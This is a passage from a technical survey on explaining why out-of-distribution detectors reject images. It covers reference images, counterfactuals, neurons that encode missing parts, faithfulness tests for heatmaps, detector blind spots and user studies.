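The square is extra compared with any digit, but the missing part depends on which digit is the reference. Compared with a 7, the image lacks the top stroke. Compared with a 4, it lacks the left stroke and the crossbar, and compared with a 1, it lacks nothing. An explanation that mentions a missing part should therefore name the reference class. It should also keep the sign, which the transposed-weight maps for spiking networks discarded.

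Whether the missing stroke contributed to the rejection depends on the detector. The image differs from the digit 7 in 7 pixels, from the digit 1 in 4 pixels and from the digit 4 in 9 pixels. A detector that uses the difference from the nearest class as its score, with a threshold of 3, gives the image a score of 4 and rejects it. Drawing the top stroke lowers the difference from the digit 7 to 4 pixels but raises the difference from the digit 1 to 7 pixels. The score stays at 4, so the missing stroke did not contribute to this detector's rejection.

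Now suppose the network predicts "7" and the detector measures the distance only to that class. The score is 7, and drawing the stroke lowers it to 4, so here the missing stroke did contribute to the score. The signed map is the same for both detectors, so one can see the difference only by editing the image and recomputing the score.

### The nearest training image

The simplest reference is the accepted training image most similar to the input. Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build a detector from such comparisons:

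1. Run an OOD training image through the classifier, and record the predicted class and the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Among the ID training images of that class, find the one with the closest activations.
3. Rescale the pixels of both images to the range from −1 to 1, and subtract the OOD image from the ID image. The result is the target heatmap. For ID images, the target is zero everywhere.
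4. Train a decoder network to produce these targets from the classifier's activations and predicted class alone.
5. For a new image, take the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel of the decoder's heatmap. The average over all pixels is the rejection score.

The subtraction runs in the opposite direction from the digit example, so a missing bright stroke would be positive. The score ignores the sign.

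Step 4 is the only one that uses gradients, and only for the decoder, because the classifier stays fixed. To explain a single rejection without gradients, one can apply the first three steps to the rejected image and skip the decoder.

The table compares the detector with the Mahalanobis score and with ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing a score. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the FPR95 for a ResNet classifier.

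| ID data | Heatmap detector | ReAct | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.47% / 15.37% | 91.71% / 36.52% | 92.33% / 39.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.74% / 52.73% | 84.22% / 67.78% | 73.46% / 79.46% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.28% / 54.66% | 85.53% / 61.10% | 74.99% / 68.97% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the decoder learns from thousands of OOD images. With fewer than 10,000, detection got considerably worse, especially on a WideResNet classifier.

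Only a handful of examples support the heatmaps themselves. When Hornauer and Belagiannis brightened a photograph of a horse, the map marked most of the picture as OOD but not the horse's head. For landscapes and textures, the maps highlighted regions all over the image. The decoder doesn't take the image as input or retrieve a reference, so two images with the same activations and predicted class get the same heatmap. In a ResNet, the last hidden layer is usually an average over all positions, so the decoder has only indirect information about where anything is. Showing the user the nearest training image is safer than showing the decoder's estimate of the difference.

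This method also fails to check that the nearest image would be accepted. The usual threshold rejects about 5% of ID images, and the nearest image could be one of them.

### False missing parts from a difference in pose

Suppose the input is a clean 1 in the fourth column, and the nearest training image is a 1 in the third column. Subtraction gives +1 for five pixels in the fourth column and −1 for five pixels in the third. The difference map shows a missing stroke beside an extra one, although the digits differ only in position. Moving the training image one column to the right makes every difference zero. Neighbouring positive and negative areas of the same shape suggest this kind of misalignment. In photographs, a change of angle, scale or lighting also produces misleading differences and is harder to undo.

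*Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences* (2020) compares the features at each pixel of the input with the most similar features anywhere in several normal images, so an object can move without causing a difference. The paper's reasons for not subtracting the nearest normal image include that the two images may not be aligned and that a small collection may contain no image that resembles the input in every respect.

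However, this matching can overlook missing parts, because the empty place where a stroke should be may match an empty place elsewhere in the references. Features that also describe the surrounding area reduce this problem. One could also look for parts of the reference that have no match in the input.

For objects photographed from any angle, *PAD* (2023) estimates the object's pose, renders a normal object in the same pose, and subtracts one object's features from the other's. *PADFormer* (Wang et al., 2026) measured how much the choice of reference views matters when only four are available. The AUROC was 84.2% with four neighbouring views and 76.2% with the least suitable of three selection strategies. For an explanation, it makes sense to retrieve several close images and report a part as missing only if most of them have it and the input does not.

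### The smallest change that gets an input accepted

A training image usually differs from the input in many irrelevant ways. A counterfactual avoids this by starting from the input and changing as little as possible. The search minimises

Σₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ| subject to s(x′) ≤ τ

where x′ is the changed input. Adding up absolute differences favours solutions that change only a few features.

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, solve this problem for classifiers that represent each class by one or more prototypes, which are typical points learned from the data. An input gets the class of the nearest prototype. One of their certainty measures is the relative similarity

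r(x) = (d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊)

Here d₊ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype, and d₋ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class. The system rejects inputs with r below a limit θ, so 1 − r can serve as the rejection score. This score is high for inputs that lie between classes and for inputs far from all classes.

The difficulty is that the nearest prototype can change during the search. Artelt and colleagues therefore fix one target prototype at a time and require, for every prototype j of another class, that

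(1 − θ) dⱼ ≥ (1 + θ) d₊

This turns the search into a convex quadratic programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. They solve one for each prototype and keep the solution with the smallest change.

For example, let the prototypes of two classes be at (0, 0) and (9, 0), and let θ be 0.6. The condition becomes dⱼ ≥ 4d₊, so the other prototype must be at least twice as far away as the target. An input at (4, 0) has squared distances of 16 and 25 and r = 0.22, so the system rejects it. Moving it to (3, 0) gives 9 and 36, and r = 0.6, so it is accepted. To be accepted for the other class, it would have to move to (6, 0), so (3, 0) is the closer counterfactual.

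An input at (−30, 0) has r = 0.26, and its closest counterfactual is (−9, 0). The system accepts (−9, 0), even though that point is as far from the nearest prototype as the two prototypes are from each other. A closest counterfactual lies at the edge of the accepted region, so it can still look unusual.

Another of their certainty measures uses the distance to the decision boundary. It needs only linear programmes, which are faster to solve. But it gives (−30, 0) a very high certainty, so its counterfactuals mainly explain ambiguous inputs.

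All these calculations use the prototypes and learned feature weights, and none requires derivatives of a neural network. Quadratic solvers may differentiate the constraints internally, but the constraints are simple formulas. For a black box, Artelt and colleagues use the downhill simplex method, as in the search for semifactuals. The table shows how many features each approach changed on average when the reject option used relative similarity.

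| Data (features) | One programme per prototype | Black-box search | Closest accepted training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13) | 5.68 | 11.14 | 13.00 |
| Breast tumours (30) | 12.69 | 27.64 | 30.00 |
| Fibrosis (12) | 4.07 | 10.52 | 12.00 |
| Trisomy 21 (18) | 4.39 | 16.14 | 11.00 |

In a separate test, they added noise to 30% of the features and counted how many of these the counterfactuals changed. With relative similarity, the prototype method found 96–100% of them. The closest training example found 100%, but this is automatic because a noisy value almost never equals the value in a training example. The prototype method's result is more impressive because, on the tumour data, it changed only about 13 of 30 features and still found 99% of the noisy ones. Choosing that many features at random would have found roughly 42%.

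With the boundary distance, the method found only 45–72%. Those counterfactuals changed two to four features on average, too few to include everything that was wrong. When the certainty came from class probabilities, the black-box search found a valid counterfactual in 82% of cases on the trisomy data, but in only 50% on the fibrosis data and 45% on the wine data.

Finding the smallest change is not enough for images, because that change may be invisible noise. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya et al., 2024) trains a generator to turn each rejected image into several different images that the detector classifies as normal. Training the generator requires gradients through the detector, but using it does not.

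In one test, the normal images were red digits and 1s of any colour. For an anomalous green 7, the counterfactuals were a green 1 and a red 7. A heatmap marked the horizontal bar that distinguishes a 7 from a 1, but missed the colour. Counterfactuals suit such a case better because the wrong colour isn't confined to one part of the digit.

To check whether the detector accepts the counterfactuals, Liznerski and colleagues also measured how well its score separates them from normal test images. The ideal AUROC here is 50%, or chance. It was between 44% and 55% for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but between 72% and 82% for MNIST digits. Many of the digit counterfactuals therefore still scored as abnormal, so each counterfactual needs checking before a user sees it.

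### Using the distance to a counterfactual as the score

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio turn this idea into a detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance*. For every class y other than the predicted class, they look for a counterfactual CF(x, y) that the classifier would assign to y. With C classes, and μ as the mean of the training data, the average distance is

D(x) = 1/(C − 1) · Σ_y ‖CF(x, y) − x‖ / ‖x − μ‖

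OOD inputs tend to lie closer to the decision boundaries, so a small distance D indicates that an input is OOD, and the rejection score is −D. D can be computed on the pixels or on the activations of the last hidden layer (the embedding space). The embedding version is faster and separated ID from OOD inputs better.

Neither of the two search methods tested uses gradients. NNCE takes the nearest training example with a different prediction. NICE starts from the input and copies feature values from that example until the prediction changes. A gradient-based search would also fit the formula.

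With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the NNCE version had an FPR95 of 13.79%, compared with 50.45% for the next-best method. On ImageNet-200 it was only slightly ahead (33.55% against 35.01%), and on CIFAR-10 three other methods had a slightly lower FPR95. The search method also affected the results. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of places as OOD data, the FPR95 was 48.57% with NICE and 60.59% with NNCE. Computing counterfactuals for all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 took 8.74 milliseconds per image. Using only the 25 most probable classes took 2.24 milliseconds and raised the FPR95 to 14.93%.

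These counterfactuals change the predicted class, but the system may still reject them. Suppose the boundary between two classes is at 5 and the rejected input is at 4. A counterfactual at 5.1 is only 0.1 from the boundary, while the input is 1 away. If we ignore the division by the distance to the mean, the counterfactual gets a higher rejection score than the input, so the system would reject it too. NNCE's counterfactuals are real training examples and more likely to be accepted, but NNCE doesn't check this either.

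A point in embedding space can't be viewed as an image, so Stoica and colleagues explain a rejection by showing the training images with the closest embeddings, both from the predicted class and from the others. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The nearest 3s looked different from the 8, and the 8's embedding was closer to the 2s, which suggests an unknown class. In another case, the network classified an oddly written 5 as a 0, but the nearest images were 5s and clearly resembled it. That suggests a known class with an unfamiliar appearance. The rejection score alone can't distinguish between these two cases. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that these are only case studies, without a user study or a quantitative test of the explanations.

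### What a semifactual rules out

A semifactual shows that a particular change would not get the input accepted, but it doesn't show that the changed part was irrelevant. In the earlier photograph with ink and a ruler, removing the ruler lowers the score from 15 to 12, still above the threshold of 10. "Even without the ruler, the system would have rejected it" is therefore true, although the ruler contributed as much to the score as the ink. In the digit example, drawing the top stroke left the nearest-class score at 4, so the change made no difference. Reporting the score before and after the change lets a user distinguish these cases.

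Artelt and Hammer tested whether their semifactuals avoid the features that caused a rejection. In the same kind of noise test, the semifactuals included only 8–21% of the noisy features, which they take as a sign that semifactuals identify irrelevant features. This evidence is weak because each semifactual changed only about one feature. On the wine data, choosing one feature at random would include about 8% of the noisy features, and choosing three different ones would include 23%. The semifactuals included 11–14%, which is below chance only if the test counted all three semifactuals together rather than separately.

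### Neurons that respond to something missing

A missing part can also raise a rejection score through neurons that become more active when the part is absent. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can result from a negative connection to a unit that detects the concept, combined with another source of activation, such as a bias.

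For example, suppose a neuron computes 6 − 5c, where c is 1 if the pyloric opening is visible and 0 if it isn't. Its activation is 1 for accepted pylorus images and 6 for the polyp, so it adds (6 − 1)² = 25 to a squared distance. Tracing the activation back by multiplying inputs by weights assigns 6 to the bias and −5 × 0 = 0 to the opening, so none of the activation is attributed to the pixels. The same calculation on an accepted image assigns −5 to the opening, which shows that its presence keeps the neuron's activation low.

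Hesse and colleagues call this non-target attribution. They compute attribution for the same output, but on inputs from other classes, some of which contain the concept. In one test, they trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. For the "no green pixel" output, ordinary attribution marked the red and blue pixels. On images with a green pixel, attribution for the same output gave that pixel a negative value.

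To find out how common such neurons are, they searched ImageNet images for the 48 × 48 patches that least activate each channel of a network's last layer. They then pasted these patches into a corner of the 100 images that most activate that channel. In a ResNet-50, the average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches lowered it only to 0.16. The effect was statistically significant for 2,036 of 2,048 channels.

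Pasting eight such patches into correctly classified images changed 84% of the predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches can also contain evidence for another class. When Hesse and colleagues allowed the patches only to suppress activations, they changed 8.2% of the predictions, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Absence therefore affects predictions, but far fewer than 84% of them.

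In their skin-lesion experiment, every benign training image contained a colourful patch, and no malignant one did. Penalising the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign" was not enough, because the network still used the absence of the patch as evidence for "malignant". It correctly classified only 17% of malignant images that contained a patch. Penalising both uses raised this to 43%.

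The attribution maps in this work come from Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives between a blank image and the input, and the penalties also require gradients. Searching for patches and pasting them in needs only forward passes, so it could carry over to rejection in two ways:

- Cover the part in accepted images of the predicted class, and check whether the rejection score rises.
- Paste patches from accepted images into the rejected one, and look for those that lower its score more than random patches do.

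There is no evidence yet that either test works for rejection scores, because Hesse and colleagues measured activations and class predictions. The edges of a pasted patch could raise the score and hide the effect of the patch's content. A typical patch might also lower the score of any image. If it lowers the score just as much for accepted images that already show the part, the drop doesn't prove that the rejected image lacked anything.

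They also point out that counterfactuals made by swapping regions can't show whether an input was rejected for something present or something missing, because a swap removes one thing and adds another. Copying the left three columns of the 7 into the rejected digit both erases the square and draws the top stroke. This lowers the nearest-class score from 4 to 0, but erasing the square alone would have done the same. It is better to make the two edits separately.

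### Choosing the reference

A good reference is accepted by the system, close to the input, plausible, and different in only a few places. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a paper on deepfake detectors, uses similar criteria but also requires the changes to concentrate on the regions the detector used. This works for artifacts but is risky for missing parts, because an attribution map may be blank where the part should be.

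Plausibility matters because a small change to an input can alter the decision without explaining it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* distinguishes true counterfactuals from adversarial examples, in which a barely visible, noise-like change alters the decision. Such a change reveals a weakness in the model but doesn't show the user what to fix in the input.

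The criteria can conflict even in the digit example. The table uses the nearest-class detector with its threshold of 3.

| Reference or edited image | Pixels changed | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel of the square erased | 1 | 3 | Accepted, but most of the square remains |
| Top stroke added, square kept | 3 | 4 | Still rejected, so only a semifactual |
| Whole square erased | 4 | 0 | Accepted, plausible and changed in one place |
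| A complete 7 | 7 | 0 | Accepted, but adds a stroke that need not be there |

The closest counterfactual changes a single pixel, but telling the user that this pixel was the problem would be misleading. Erasing the whole square changes more pixels but gives a better explanation. The changed input must be accepted, and after that, plausibility should come before the number of pixels changed. The number of separate places changed is also a better guide than the number of pixels, because a person sees the four pixels as one square.

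If two classes are plausible, showing a reference for each is best. For the digit, the explanation could read: "The system would accept this image as a 1 if the square were erased. To be a complete 7, it would also need a top stroke, but adding that stroke alone does not get it accepted."

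## Testing whether an explanation of a rejection can be trusted

If an explanation claims that the system would accept an image of a digit without the square on it, anyone can check this by erasing the square and resubmitting the image. A heatmap contains no prediction that definite, and people read at least three claims into it. One is that the highlighted parts raised the detector's rejection score. Another is that those parts are what is wrong with the input. People may also assume that seeing the map helps them decide what to do.

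An explanation can identify a real fault in an input without showing why the detector rejected it. Suppose a photograph of a skin lesion has ink beside the lesion, but the detector rejects it because the flash gave the whole picture a blue tint. A map that highlights the whole picture evenly matches the cause of the rejection. A map that outlines only the ink identifies a real fault, but a doctor who cleans the skin and uses the same flash will get another rejection.

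Papers sometimes test one claim and report another. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* calls its explanations "largely faithful" because the type of fault they indicate matches the true type for 73.8% of anomalies on average. That agreement is evidence that the explanations match what is wrong with the product, but it is weak evidence that they reflect the detector's reasons, because if the detector rejected a product for the wrong reason, a faithful explanation would disagree with the true fault type.

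| Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Plant a known artifact and measure overlap | The map marks what is wrong with the input |
| Repair the highlighted region and resubmit | The map matches the detector's reasons |
| Repair a random region of equal size | The repair itself did not cause the change |
| Randomize the model's weights | The map depends on what the network learned |
| Repeat with new seeds | The map is reproducible |
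| Compare with a central blob | The map contains more than a guess about where artifacts usually are |
| Compare people's decisions with and without the map | The map helps a person decide |

### A test sequence

The first six tests need no participants, and it makes sense to run them in this order:

1. Add an artifact to photographs that the system accepts, at random positions, and keep the copies that it rejects. Nothing else has changed, so the artifact caused the rejection. Measure how much of each map falls on it.
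2. Repair the highlighted region and check whether the system accepts the result. Record the score before and after, since a large drop can still end above the threshold.
3. Repair a random region of the same size and shape.
4. Replace the network's weights with random ones, recompute the class centroids, and make the map again. If it hardly changes, it mostly shows the content of the picture, such as its edges.
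5. Repeat the explanation with new random seeds, then retrain the network with new seeds and repeat everything.
6. Put a map that ignores the detector, such as a blob in the centre, through the same tests.

Martinez Seras and colleagues added squares to handwritten digits but judged the maps by eye, so they completed only half of the first step. For tabular data, the splitting test that Zadorozhny and colleagues proposed for medical records serves a similar purpose.

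If the artifact was planted, restoring the original pixels repairs the image perfectly and avoids unfamiliar fills. But restoring a region that the artifact didn't touch changes nothing, so the random control measures only how often a random region covers the artifact. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore worth repeating on photographs that the system rejected in normal use. These need a fill, and the control shows how much the fill alone changes the score.

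Suppose that in 100 rejected photographs, repairing the area marked by the map gets 70 accepted, repairing a random area gets 6 accepted, and repairing a central blob gets 45 accepted. The map beats the random area by 64 percentage points but the blob by only 25. If only the map's repair succeeds on 35 photographs and only the blob's on 10, the difference of 25 has a standard error of about 6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, most of the map's success would come from the artifacts being near the middle.

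A map that stays the same between runs isn't necessarily faithful. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) studied networks that label every pixel of an image. They masked the most highlighted fifth of the pixels inside an object and measured the drop in the network's confidence, then did the same outside the object. Maps made by masking regions led to the largest drop inside the object and the smallest effect outside it, but they were the least stable when the image changed slightly. A gradient-based map was the fastest and most stable but less faithful. Stability tests can help find noise, but they can't replace the repair test.

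### Calculating overlap

In a photograph divided into 100 squares, an artifact, such as ink, covers 4 squares. If a map places 12 of its 20 points of attribution on the ink, the share of relevance on the artifact is 12/20 = 60%. An evenly spread map would place 4% there.

Another common measure first turns the map into a marked area. If the 8 highest squares include 3 of the 4 ink squares, the intersection over union is

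IoU = 3 / (8 + 4 − 3) = 0.33

Eight random squares would contain 0.32 ink squares on average and have an IoU of about 0.03. The map is clearly better than chance on both measures.

But if the ink lies on the four middle squares, a fixed map that always marks the eight squares in the middle contains all of it. This map ignores both the detector and the photograph, yet its IoU is 4/8 = 0.5, higher than the real map's. For this reason, the first step places artifacts at random positions.

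A faithful map can also have a low overlap. If the detector responds only to the ink's sharp end, which covers one square, a faithful map marks only that square and has an IoU of 0.25. Software that finds ink would get an IoU of 1 without any information about the detector. Overlap therefore tests the detector and the map together, so a low value doesn't show which of them failed. Planted artifacts that don't change the rejection score are a further check, because a faithful map should not highlight them.

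### Heatmaps for AI-generated photographs

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls to a detector of AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. Platforms approve refunds based on review photographs, and a moderator who rejects one may have to justify the decision on appeal. The dataset contains 169,751 real photographs and 16,776 images from ten generators.

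The first problem they found was in the detector. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999 on held-out images, where 1 is perfect. When they converted the generated test images to the file format of the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had largely learned to recognise the file format. A heatmap cannot show that the detector relies on file format, because the format has no location in the picture.

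They first tried to fix the problem by converting only the generated training images. The retrained detector gave generated images in their original format a median probability of only 0.0004 of being generated, so it seems to have relied on traces of the conversion. For the final detector, they converted both classes the same way, which raised the score on files in their original formats to 0.892.

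One study compared 15 attribution methods with three maps that ignore the detector: random noise, a central blob and the edges in the image. To test each map, the researchers blurred regions in order of importance and averaged the drop in the detector's score. A method passed if the 95% confidence interval for its drop minus the random map's drop lay entirely above zero. The test images were fully generated images and real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region.

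With the detector from the first repair, no method passed on 100 edited photographs. But the detector had classified 96 of them as real, so there were few detections to explain. Two methods passed on 60 generated images, which is about as many as chance would produce across the 26 comparisons in both sets.

The final detector flagged 75 of 200 edited photographs. With this detector, 12 methods passed on the edited photographs and 8 on the generated images. The negative result therefore came from the earlier detector, not from heatmaps in general. The table shows some of the final detector's results. The last column measures how well a map ranks pixels inside the edited region above those outside it, where 1 is perfect.

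| Map | Advantage over random, edited | Advantage over random, generated | Match with edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.466 |
| Pool decomposition | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Central blob | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

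The four methods in the top rows passed on both sets of images, while the blob and Grad-CAM passed on neither. RISE also passed on both, with advantages of 0.177 and 0.106, but its maps had positive values on only 5 of the 200 edited photographs, too few to judge their location. RISE, occlusion and attention rollout (which combines the network's attention weights across layers) had the largest effects on the score, and all three work without gradients.

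The two kinds of test gave conflicting results about which maps were good. Occlusion passed the deletion test but matched the edited region much worse than the blob did. Pool decomposition, which divides the network's final summary of the image among its patches, passed it on both sets even though it located the edits worse than random noise did. The blob did well on location mainly because large edits tend to be central. On the largest edits it scored 0.925 against 0.743 for the region ensemble, but on small ones it scored 0.290 against 0.336. The outlines used as the right answer were also imprecise. With one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region specified for editing.

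Passing the deletion test is weaker evidence than it seems. Occlusion has an advantage in the test because it makes its maps by blurring parts of the input, and the test also uses blur. With the earlier detector, switching the fill from blur to the average colour changed one superpixel method's result from −0.755 to +2.359, although neither result was statistically reliable. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this check on the final detector. Attention rollout doesn't use the detector's final layers, so it would produce the same map if those layers had learned a different rule. Randomizing those layers would reveal this, but a deletion test alone wouldn't.

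Kuturin and colleagues conclude that they have not demonstrated a faithful explanation. They would show moderators the region ensemble, a combination of three region-based maps, but only "as a localiser, not an explanation".

### When the evidence is spread over the whole image

Even a perfect heatmap can fail the repair test if the evidence isn't in one particular place. For example, Kuturin and colleagues point out that the signs of AI generation are statistical patterns in texture, spread over the whole picture.

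For example, suppose a detector rejects images that score above 7, and each of an image's 100 patches contributes 0.1, for a total of 10. Repairing the 20 patches that a heatmap ranks highest lowers the score to 8, but so does repairing any other 20, so the heatmap can't beat the random control. Repairing any 30 patches would get the image accepted. A correct explanation would describe the whole image, such as "the picture has an unusual texture throughout". If instead one patch contributes 4 and the other 99 share the remaining 6, repairing that one patch gets the image accepted, so a heatmap is useful.

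Real images lie in between. Eight methods beat the random map even on fully generated images, so the evidence in those images was not perfectly uniform. But the best methods beat it by clearly less than they did on edited photographs.

The ranking of the methods may not hold for OOD rejection, because this detector learned from both real and generated images, while most OOD detectors learn only from ID data. Distributed evidence is still a problem, since a blue tint, a blurred lens or a different scanner affects every region. Cheng and colleagues found that OOD detection relies on combinations of most regions, which suggests that compact evidence may not be the normal case. Heatmaps are more likely to work for local artefacts such as ink or a ruler. If repairing the highlighted region doesn't get the image accepted, and neither does repairing a random one, it is reasonable to try repairing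 the whole image, for example by correcting its colour balance.

As with the earlier detector, if an OOD system accepts most of the test images, the maps for those images cannot explain a rejection. Evaluators should test the maps on rejected images and report the wrongly accepted ones separately. When Kuturin and colleagues scored every edit that the final detector missed as zero, the region ensemble's match with the edited region fell from 0.466 to 0.200.

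### When the score changes by a different internal route

A repair test measures only the final score, which can change for reasons unrelated to the original decision. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows this for image classifiers using the insertion test, which starts from a blank image, adds pixels back in the map's order of importance, and averages the probability of the predicted class. A high average is supposed to show that the map ranks the right pixels first.

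A method called EQO uses gradients to optimise the map for this test. On a ResNet-50, it scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. But its maps were scattered fragments that made little visual sense.

To find out how EQO achieved this, Zhang and McMillan identified the internal channels that supported the original prediction. They switched off channels in the last feature block one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the probability for the intact image, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

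ρ = insertion score with the channels off / normal insertion score

If a map works through the same channels as the original prediction, it should lose much of its score when those channels are switched off. On the ResNet-50, EQO kept 82% of its score, while the existing methods in the comparison kept between 38% (RISE) and 46%. Every method kept about 99.5% when the same number of random channels were switched off, so the loss was not simply due to having fewer channels. EQO's score therefore came mostly from channels that the original prediction did not depend on, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

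In another test, EQO's optimisation made the same network recognise a chosen class in an entirely black image in 97.1% of cases. The image contained nothing to recognise, so the optimisation must have created the evidence. A version that blocks changes that move the internal activations away from their original values reduced this to 0.1%. This version kept 42% of its score with the channels off, and its insertion score of 0.590 was still higher than that of any existing method.

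The measure ranks methods but has no threshold above which a map counts as unfaithful. Switching off channels can also put the network into an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, the corresponding test gave a ratio of 0.453 for EQO and 0.467 and 0.462 for two established methods, so it didn't single out EQO, although the black-image test did.

Zhang and McMillan tested only classifiers, but rejection scores allow the same kind of error. In the earlier Mahalanobis example with two correlated features, moving the less extreme feature further from its mean got the input accepted, although the other feature was as abnormal as before. An image edit with this effect would pass a repair test without removing the original abnormality. One can check for this by comparing the hidden features before and after the repair. The ones that made the input unusual should have moved back towards their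 normal values.

### Artifacts that the detector misses

A map can pass all these tests and still omit something wrong with the input, because the detector hardly responds to it. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, in 3,795 settings, and labelled the colours of artifacts in 11,355 images. They found that detectors usually miss more artifacts when the artifacts look unlike the region the classifier relies on, such as the lesion, than when they resemble it. This is called the "Invisible Gorilla Effect".

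On the skin photographs, feature-based detectors, which use hidden layers, had an average AUROC 7.1 points lower for ink colours dissimilar to the lesion than for similar ones. The drop was 1.5 points for confidence-based detectors, which use the classifier's output or the layer just before it. One might expect dissimilar colours to be easier to detect, since black ink looks less like a lesion than red ink does.

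Two experiments support the view that similarity to the attended region causes the difference. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares of varying brightness. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, with an AUROC that was an average of 6.31% lower for dark squares. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. This time the score detected dark squares better, and the AUROC was 4.28% lower for bright squares. The squares were the same in both experiments, so their brightness alone can't explain the result.

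In the second experiment, they recoloured the colour charts in skin photographs while keeping their texture. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%. Giving the other charts the average colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are small.

The difference is much larger for ink, where the Mahalanobis score detected red with an AUROC of 77.0% and other colours with 63.6%. The evidence is weaker, though, because only 22 images had red ink alone. The effect also depends on the layer, and in some layers of the ResNet-18, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. The effect is probably real, since it appeared with three network designs and most detectors, but the average of 7.1 points is not a good prediction for any particular system.

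Anthony and colleagues suggest that differences in artifact colour lie mainly along the high-variance directions, to which the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. To test a remedy, they used the colour charts to find the five directions that best distinguished similar from dissimilar artifacts. With these directions as the columns of U, they removed them from the features F:

F′ = (I − UUᵀ)F

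They then applied the detectors to the ink photographs. Each cell shows the AUROC before and after.

| Detector | Ink similar to the lesion | Ink of other colours |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0% → 77.5% | 63.6% → 75.8% |
| Feature norm | 75.1% → 75.3% | 52.9% → 74.5% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% → 68.5% | 63.9% → 61.0% |

The remedy nearly eliminated the gap for the first two detectors but made XOOD-M worse. Removing ten directions instead of five reduced the Mahalanobis AUROC to 53.7% for similar ink and 59.4% for other colours. Varying the colours during training was less reliable, and strong variation also lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

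If a detector misses an artifact, a faithful map of that detector will miss it too. Suppose a normal photograph scores 9, the rejection threshold is 10, a ruler adds 3 and black ink adds only 0.5. A photograph with both artifacts scores 12.5, and a faithful map highlights the ruler and leaves the ink almost blank. When the doctor removes the ruler, the score falls to 9.5 and the system accepts the photograph with the ink still in it, even though the classifier is less accurate on photographs with black ink.

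No improvement to the map can fix this. It helps to plant artifacts in several colours and positions and, before testing any maps, to record which ones the detector misses. Changing the detector, for example by removing directions, changes the scores, so the maps then need testing again.

### Do explanations of rejections help people decide?

No published user study appears to test whether explaining an OOD rejection leads to better decisions. Choi and colleagues suggest that their concept explanations can help a user judge whether a detector's mistake is understandable and whether to adopt the detector, but they did not test this with users. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) proposes showing the important features of a rejected input beside those of its nearest training examples and letting the user judge the comparison. That may be sensible, but the user still has to work out whether the explanation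 is any good. The clinician who reviewed the concepts in CAPS could recognise some of them, but this does not show that the concepts lead to better decisions.

The closest evidence comes from inspection tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens factory to inspect photographs of electronic products for defects. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from the AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. A second experiment asked 113 radiologists to find lung lesions on chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on normal and abnormal images.

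| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps helped the factory workers get better at both following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. Radiologists also did better overall, but only because they agreed with the AI more often when it was right. They overruled fewer of its mistakes. A heatmap on a rejected photograph could similarly make a doctor less likely to question a false rejection. However, these participants were looking for defects and lesions, not judging why a system had rejected an image.

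*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) included OOD inputs, but it explained the model's predictions, not rejections. In randomized experiments on three tasks, people found the AI more useful when they could interact with the explanations, but their performance improved little. According to the paper, such explanations may also reinforce people's biases.

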